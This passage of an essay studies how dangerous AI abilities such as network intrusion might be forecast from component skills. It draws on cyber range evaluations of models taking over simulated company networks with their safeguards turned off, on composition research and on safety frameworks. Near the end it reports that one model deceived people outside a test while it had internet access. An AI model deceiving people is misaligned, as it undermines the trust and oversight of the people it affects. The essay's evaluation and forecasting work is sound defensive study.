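The log-odds of the component scores are 0 and 0.62. If they keep rising by 0.62 per step, they reach 1.86 after two more steps. That is a success rate of 86.5% on each component, which gives a composite score of $0.865^5 \approx 48\%$. Extending the composite's own scores of 3.1% and 11.6% instead gives a higher forecast. Their log-odds are −3.43 and −2.03, and two more steps of the same size bring them to 0.78, or 68%.

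| Compute | Each skill | Composite, from the skills | Composite, from its own trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 50% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 10× | 65% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| 100× | 78% | 28% | 35% |
| 1,000× | 86% | 48% | 68% |

If the skills keep to their trend, the forecast from the composite's own scores is 20 points too high, but if the composite's log-odds rise steadily instead, the component forecast is 20 points too low. You can't tell from the first two models which will happen.

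The forecaster also has to estimate these scores from a limited number of questions. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the log-odds at the first two scales, the forecast is

$$y_4 = y_2 + 2(y_2-y_1) = 3y_2 - 2y_1$$

which triples any error in the second score and doubles any error in the first. Suppose each model answers 100 composite questions. On average they get about 3 and 12 right, but 1 and 15 would not be unusual, and neither would 5 and 9. The first pair leads to a forecast of 98% and the second to 26%. A 95% interval runs from about 11% to 98%, which is no use to anybody. There is also a 4% chance that the smaller model gets every question wrong, which leaves no log-odds to extend.

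Testing each of the five skills on 100 questions takes a similar amount of work, because every composite question involves all five. The skills in this example are equally hard, so the forecaster can pool the 500 answers. This narrows the interval to between 27% and 68%, which is still wide but rules out both failure and near-perfection. The gain depends on a component question taking less work than a composite one. With only 20 questions per skill, the interval would be about 8% to 84%, hardly better than before.

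Measuring component skills has a clearer advantage with smaller models. A model with a tenth of the first model's compute would succeed at each skill about 35% of the time and at the composite task only 0.5% of the time. It would have a 59% chance of scoring zero on 100 composite questions, but the forecaster could already measure its component skills quite well and begin to project them.

### If the models can't combine the skills

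All of this assumes that combination ability, $\kappa$, is 1. If it stays at 0.2, the largest model in the example will succeed on about 10% of composite questions instead of 48%, even with the same component scores.

The composite test that was too noisy to extrapolate can detect this. The second model should get about 12 of 100 composite questions right if $\kappa = 1$, and about 2 if $\kappa = 0.2$. If $\kappa$ were 1, a score of 2 or lower would occur less than once in 2,000 tests. A forecaster should therefore run the composite test even while scores are very low, and use it to check the product instead of fitting a trend to it.

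The check gives $\kappa$ for the current model, but a larger model may have a different value. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), models applied two functions in a row, such as looking something up and then transforming the result. The compositionality gap is the share of examples that a model gets wrong even though it gets both steps right separately. This gap fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 39% in the 405-billion-parameter one, which corresponds to a rise in $\kappa$ from 0.28 to 0.61. In the five-skill example, those two values would give final forecasts of 14% and 30%. The 30% is probably still too high, because a chain of five skills has four handovers. If each one succeeded 61% of the time, $\kappa$ would be about 0.14 and the forecast about 7%.

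The gap didn't shrink between the 70- and 405-billion-parameter models, so a forecaster in 2024 might reasonably have expected it to stay near 40%. Then developers trained models to reason at length. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. The gap fell less for DeepSeek's reasoning model, from 41% to 31%. Extrapolating $\kappa$ from past models would not have accounted for the cause of the larger improvement.

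*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) shows how badly a component forecast can go wrong. The researchers taught frozen language models skills such as shifting the digits of a number to the left or swapping neighbouring digits, and stored each skill as a small learned block that they could insert in the prompt. The models performed most of the skills nearly perfectly one at a time. When they had to apply two skills in a single call, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When they applied the two skills over two calls, with the first result written out, average accuracy was 88% to 100%.

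Practice helped mostly with the particular blocks that were practiced together. After the researchers retrained skills alongside fixed partners, one model combined them with a median accuracy of 98%. Accuracy fell to 12.7% when they swapped in new blocks that had learned the same operations, although every new block scored at least 90% alone. Here the ability to combine two skills was specific to a pair of learned blocks rather than general to the model. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and learned these skills in an unusual way, so ordinary models may well do better.

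### When small-model results carry over

Most of the forecasts in the table extend results from weaker models to stronger ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* studied when this works for pretraining loss, fitting scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and testing them on one with 268 million. The method of counting parameters made little difference. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training reduced the squared error on the test model by 98%, and thorough tuning of the training settings mattered most. Such tuning is practical at this size, since one run of a 1-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 1,024 runs of a 34-million-parameter model.

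The laws held up over about an eightfold increase in size, or roughly 60 times the compute. Beyond that range, fits to independent samples of 128 runs disagreed widely. A forecast that far from the data depends mostly on the floor of the loss curve, about which small models provide very little information. The paper therefore recommends using a few widely spaced model sizes rather than many close together. Forecasts can reach further under good conditions. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that a preregistered forecast, based on runs with 300 times less compute, predicted the loss of the team's largest model to within 0.2%.

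An accurate loss forecast helps predict abilities only if the training data stay the same. A forecaster can then predict the next model's loss and estimate that model's skills from the relationship between loss and component scores in the smaller models. If the developer adds a large set of exercises for one of the five skills, the relationship no longer holds for that skill. *Small-Scale Experiments* therefore limits its advice to research that changes the model but not the data.

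König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, examine the problem more generally, using four kinds of validity from the social sciences. Statistical validity is about having enough data. Internal validity means that an effect is causal, and external validity means that it also holds for the model of interest. Construct validity means that the experiment measures what the researcher wanted to measure. Experiments on small models usually do well on statistical and internal validity, and the main danger is that they lack external validity. König and colleagues stress that small models alone can't establish external validity, so researchers have to check the result at a larger scale.

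They also argue that emergent behaviour, by definition, can't be studied in models below the threshold. That is too pessimistic for forecasting, because component tests, fine-tuning and hints all measure something that weak models *can* do. But each method has a problem with construct validity, since a skill tested alone, a fine-tuned ability or success with a hint may not be the same as the ability in question. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research. Researchers often fine-tune a model on private text for several passes to imitate pretraining that includes such text once, and so overestimate how much a pretrained model would leak.

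Observational laws have a different weakness. Newer models need less compute to reach a given test score, but it's hard to tell whether this is because their architectures improved or because developers made the training data more like the tests, since both happened over the same years. The cause matters little for predicting next year's score on a popular test, as long as both changes continue, but it matters a great deal for unusual tasks that developers haven't trained for, which may include many dangerous abilities.

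### A fair test

The Delphi models would suit the missing comparison. They range from 447 million to 25 billion parameters across twelve levels of compute, and every level except the highest now has three training runs. Organisers could write new composite tasks with known components, set a fixed threshold for each, and give forecasters results from the small models only. Because the large Delphi models are already public, forecasters would have to publish their predictions before anyone ran the new tasks on those models. The test would be stricter if it used a model still in training.

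Howe's blind tests are the best template for the rules. Howe reported the predictions that failed, including four that met preset conditions for abandoning a claim. Defining an event as a fraction of a model's best score failed twice, so Howe switched to fixed thresholds. After finding that a fit with a single negative example was meaningless, Howe required at least five on each side of any split between fitting and testing.

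The negative examples should include composite tasks on which the large model stays below the threshold even though it masters every component. A method that multiplies component scores will give false alarms on those tasks. Some tasks will turn out this way by chance, but the organisers could make more by training a model on data that never combines certain skills.

A new forecasting method needs to be compared with good baselines. In *Meta Models* (2026), several methods predicted the loss of the same seven withheld Delphi runs. The paper's own method had an average error of 0.009 nats. A standard scaling law that the researchers fitted had an error of 0.149, about 16 times as large, but the Delphi team's earlier forecast was off by only 0.018. Readers who saw only the comparison with the scaling law would have greatly overestimated the improvement. A test of component forecasts should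 compare them with direct extrapolation, a formula based on compute and loss, hinting, fine-tuning, and observational laws.

Each forecaster would give a probability that the large model passes the threshold on each task, and the organisers would average the Brier scores. If the model passes on 40% of the tasks, a forecaster who always answers 40% scores 0.24, so a method adds nothing unless it scores below 0.24. The test also needs many tasks. If component information improves the Brier score by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across tasks, about 144 tasks are needed for the average improvement to be twice its standard error, and more if many tasks share the same components.

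To find out what composition adds, each method should make its forecasts three times: without component scores, with them, and with both component scores and results on shorter composites. The total amount of testing should stay the same, so that the comparison shows whether the extra information is more useful than the tests it replaces. For example, if component scores make hinting more accurate, composition is useful even if the product formula alone does badly.

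The organisers should repeat the comparison with forecasts from models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times less compute than the target. At the 10-fold gap, many composites will already score well above chance, and direct extrapolation will probably be hard to beat. Component scores should help most at the larger gaps, where the composites still score close to zero. If component scores don't improve the forecasts there, forecasters would do better to spend their testing budget on hints or fine-tuning.

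## Anticipating dangerous abilities built from separate skills

Breaking into a company's computer network is a good real-world case for applying composition theory, because it takes many skills and a model that has most of them can still fail to complete an attack. The best data come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. AISI publishes how many steps of an attack each model completes and how often it finishes the whole attack.

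### Do the step counts fit the product rule?

The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average in ten runs and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in three of its ten runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished six of ten.

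The share of attacks finished jumped from zero to three in ten, but the number of steps completed had given some warning, because Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through.

To test the product rule, suppose that every step has the same chance of success $p$, that the steps are independent, and that a run ends at the first failure. A model completes step $i$ only if it succeeds at all of the first $i$ steps, so the average number of completed steps is

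$$\bar n=\sum_{i=1}^{32}p^{\,i}=\frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the chance of finishing, $p^{32}$:

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| Implied success per step | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| Implied share of runs finished | 22% | 46% |
| Runs actually finished | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Both models finished less often than the rule implies, but ten attempts per model are too few to show much. With a true rate of 46%, Mythos Preview would finish three or fewer of ten runs about 25% of the time. With a true rate of 22%, Opus 4.6 would finish none about 9% of the time. If both rates were right, the two models together would finish three or fewer of their 20 runs only about 5% of the time, so the rule is probably too optimistic here. This test is rough because the averages come from the same 20 runs. The later checkpoint's improvement from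 three finished runs to six could also be luck.

Hard single steps would explain the shortfall. Suppose a model always succeeds at every step except the eighteenth, which it passes a third of the time. It then averages $17 + 15/3 = 22$ steps, exactly as Mythos Preview did, but finishes only 33% of its runs instead of 46%. A hard step fairly late in the chain lets every run collect many steps and then stops most of them. (A hard step near the start would have the opposite effect, because most runs that got past it would finish.)

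The failed runs fit this explanation. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged nearly 18 steps. If every step were equally hard, they should have averaged about 13. Opus 4.6's failed runs averaged 16 steps, compared with an expected 12.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a more direct example. GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that it can't tell from such results whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep planning over a long attack. Starting some runs just after step 11 would help distinguish the two. If GLM-5.2 then made good progress, the problem was probably the one step.

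In practice, the model can keep trying after a failure until it has used 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven earlier models, found that performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the token budget and did not level off. The implied 97.6% is therefore the chance of getting past a step within the budget, and a forecast for these ranges has to specify both the model and the budget.

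More attempts would be affordable. With about 39 attempts, the gap between 30% and 46% would be twice its standard error. AISI estimates that a full run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 39 runs would cost about $3,300.

### Single skills and whole scenarios

The security company Irregular tests both separate skills and multi-step scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

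| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-step scenarios | 27% | 59% |

If each scenario used each of the three skills once, the product rule would predict a rise in success from 41% to 52%, or about a quarter, but success on the scenarios more than doubled. The rule can still explain this if a typical scenario uses the first two skills three or four times each. Otherwise, the model must have become better at combining the skills. We can't tell from the scores which happened. Some scenarios must require less skill at avoiding detection than the separate tests do, since GPT-6 Astra succeeds at 59% of the scenarios but only 52% of those tests.

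Two of the three skill tests are no longer useful for forecasting, because a model can't score above 100%. Irregular would need harder tests to measure further progress on those skills.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that testing tasks separately understates the risk. At any given time, however, such tests should overstate it, because good scores on separate tasks make a model look more capable of a whole attack than it is. The danger comes later, when models get better at combining tasks but their scores on the separate tasks hardly change.

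### The range that nobody expected to fall

AISI has since built a much harder network, Zero Energy. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weak path planted for the model to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

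GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives median times of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at costs of $429 and $168. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results are therefore strong evidence of what the models can do in a simulation, but weaker evidence of what an attacker could do to a real company that monitors its network.

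Small improvements on many equally hard steps would not easily produce a jump this large. Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate was 5%, the error rate per step would have had to fall at least twelvefold between it and the newer models. It seems more likely that the older model was stuck at one or two hard steps, or that the newer ones had gained an ability that most of the attack depends on. AISI saw the newer models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges.

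Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". This informal forecast, made by the people who knew the network best, was wrong. A formal forecast from component skills would also have been difficult. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can discover an attack path by itself. The designers hadn't planned a path, so they had no list of required steps, and a list based on earlier ranges would probably have left out running experiments and repairing tools.

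Trends in time horizons did not predict much better. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Lyptus Research estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Going from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, which is two years at AISI's first rate and 14 months at its second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both of AISI's trends.

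AISI cautions that its fitted curve is not a prediction. The curve is based on few models, and only six of the test tasks take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite can't measure how much further the model's time horizon extends.

### Which combinations to test

Nobody can test every combination of skills. A list of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, even ignoring order. Testing each combination ten times, at $85 an attempt, would cost about $4 million for the pairs and $137 million for the triples. Shorter tasks would be cheaper, but real attacks often need far more than three skills.

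Security researchers usually start from threats. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) examines an attack from beginning to end and looks for stages that existing tests don't cover. Irregular builds its scenarios from attack trees, diagrams of the conditions an attacker must meet before each step. AISI also designs its cyber ranges around risk models, according to Ghanem's 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Starting from threats directs the testing budget to combinations of skills that would do real damage, but it misses any that experts haven't imagined.

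Random sampling, as in SKILL-MIX, doesn't require anyone to imagine the dangerous combinations first, but it is a poor way to find rare dangers. If one in 1,000 skill triples is dangerous, 300 random tests have only a 26% chance of including one. Random samples can still measure a model's general ability to combine skills. If a model fails all 300 tests, its average success rate on such combinations is below 1%, with 95% confidence. If next month's model succeeds at 30 of them, the change is large enough to justify running the expensive threat-based tests.

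Component scores can narrow the search further. Suppose a model performs 20 of the 100 skills at least 90% of the time. Those 20 form 1,140 triples, less than 1% of the total. For these triples, the model needs only the ability to combine the skills, which can improve quickly with a little training. Testers could rank these triples by how much harm they might do and test the most dangerous first. They should still test some triples outside this group, since tests of single skills can miss an ability that a model shows only within a larger task.

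Long tasks cover many pairs at once. A model that succeeds at a task with ten skills must have made all the combinations that the task needs. A failure says much less. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network and never reached the industrial part. The test therefore revealed almost nothing about its ability to attack industrial equipment. (The later checkpoint finished three of ten attempts.)

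Skills can also combine across models. In tests described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model used progress that another model had already made in the target system. A forecast based on either model alone would not account for this.

### Predicting harm from public benchmarks

For many dangers, the important composite is a person working with a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it:

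$$U=\frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}$$

A value of 2 means that the model doubles what people achieve. Measuring this takes months, because researchers must recruit people and give them safe substitutes for dangerous tasks. Meanwhile, developers release new models. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose to predict uplift from public test scores, $BM_1$ to $BM_n$:

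$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1+\beta_2 BM_2+\dots+\beta_n BM_n$$

Researchers would estimate the weights from models already tested in human trials. They would then run a new trial only as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift passed a set level. The predictors would differ between dangers. For biology they might be graduate-level exams and a test of following instructions, while for computer security they might be tests of general coding and exploit-writing.

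This is still only a proposal, and there is hardly any data to fit it with. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations of uplift on harmful tasks, but only five report ratios. Those five provide nine values across several tasks. The values are also noisy. In Anthropic's trials on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 2.1 the first time and 1.5 in a later trial.

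The formula has a deeper problem with sudden gains. If people can't do a task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and $U$ is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues rightly treat this as the most serious warning, but no regression can fit an infinite value. Predicting the success rate of people using the model would avoid this problem. The formula also adds scores together, as observational laws do. If the task needs every skill, the formula will overestimate uplift for a model with one serious weakness, and then underestimate the gain when a developer fixes that weakness.

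The safe substitutes need checking too. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute task if it predicts similar tasks with an $R^2$ above 0.25, which leaves up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained. In an appendix they recommend a minimum *correlation* of 0.25, which would explain only about 6% of the variation. Both thresholds are too low for deciding that a model is safe.

### What the rules require

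Developers' safety frameworks set out which abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, which would include those from unexpected combinations of skills. None scored above 25% on specifying how much risk the company would accept.

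Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. Without a margin, a model reaches the threshold only when it already has the dangerous ability. OpenAI's "Critical" level for computer security, for example, applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. GPT-5.6 Sol was one level below, at "High". OpenAI then announced, after preliminary tests of a nearly finished model, that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, which it had not yet released.

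The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to define tiers of risk and forecast when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The code also requires a safety margin to allow for later improvements in capability and for tests that don't reveal everything a model can do, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Companies must normally update their report on their most capable models at least every six months. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it.

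Some frameworks have set numerical thresholds for retesting. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods), or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and related methods. Such thresholds can change, and Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened a company's commitments without a clear reason.

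These intervals between assessments are long compared with how far ahead forecasters have been able to predict. Emergence laws have given a lead of about fourfold in compute at best and less than twofold at worst, so a forecast made at one assessment might not hold until the next. Six months is also a long time in computer security, because the length of task that a model can complete grows about 2.4 times in that period if it doubles every 4.7 months.

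A margin in compute protects against steady improvement in the component skills, but not against a change in the ability to combine them. In the earlier example with five skills at 90%, training on compositions raised the success rate on the whole task from 3% to 47%, and this could take very little compute. Developers should therefore retest whenever they add training on long tasks or on combinations of relevant skills, even if no test is scheduled. This applies even to training unrelated to attacks. The Decoder reports that AISI sees the gains in hacking as a by-product of broader progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

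### Missed warnings and false alarms

How cautious should a forecaster be? Let $M$ be the cost of failing to prepare for an ability that appears, and $F$ the cost of preparing for one that doesn't. If the ability has probability $q$, ignoring it costs $qM$ on average, and preparing for it unnecessarily costs $(1-q)F$. Preparing is the better choice when

$$q>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed warning is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, developers should prepare for any dangerous ability with more than about a 5% chance of appearing. Vaccaro and colleagues agree that missed warnings are worse. They want trials large enough to detect a dangerous level of uplift at least 95% of the time, and they would relax the usual statistical corrections for testing many hypotheses because those corrections can hide real risks.

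This makes most improvements in forecasting less useful than they seem. At a 5% threshold, forecasts of 20% and 60% lead to the same decision, so a better method helps only if it can justify a probability below 5%. That would take about 59 comparable cases in which the method put the probability below 5% and the ability did not appear, with no exceptions. No forecasting method for dangerous abilities has a record close to this.

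False alarms still matter, because a company that delays a model several times for nothing will probably start ignoring warnings. The evidence required should therefore depend on how disruptive the response is. An extra round of testing causes so little disruption that it is justified even when the probability of a dangerous ability is 1% or less, while halting a training run needs much stronger evidence.

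### Testing often instead

There is a good case for testing frequently and relying less on forecasts. If progress is smooth, regular tests give plenty of warning. Under the half-life model, an agent's time horizon must double about 1.7 times for its success rate on a task to rise from 10% to 50%, which takes about eight months at a doubling time of 4.7 months. A developer who tests every three months would therefore usually have at least five months' notice. But the tests must be able to detect a success rate of 10%. At that rate, ten attempts would all fail 35% of the time, so testers need at least twice as many. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that it says keeps running a test while the result is uncertain and stops once it is precise enough.

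Testing the best closed models also helps forecast what open-weight models will soon be able to do. AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched the abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gives defenders a few months to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards. AISI doesn't promise that open models will match the recent jumps as quickly, but four to seven months of warning compares well with most published forecasts.

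Testing also has weaknesses. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a small token budget can hide an ability. Testing only finished models is not enough, because the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a cyber range that the earlier one couldn't. Developers could require capability tests before making decisions they already control. OpenAI, for instance, requires an alignment evaluation before its staff can use a new model internally.

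The tests can also be dangerous. In one of AISI's cyber evaluations, with internet access on and the developer's safeguards off, a model behaved deceptively towards people outside the test. AISI called this the clearest real-world sign it had yet seen of risks from autonomy and deception. Frequent testing creates these conditions more often, so testers need to isolate their tests much better.

Above all, someone has to build the test before the ability appears. The Zero Energy range took five months to build and was solved the first time AISI used it on the Astra models. If the next range takes as long, its designers have to decide now which abilities will matter in five months. Even a rough forecast from component skills could help them decide, as long as it identifies the combinations that models are closest to making, even if it gets the date wrong.
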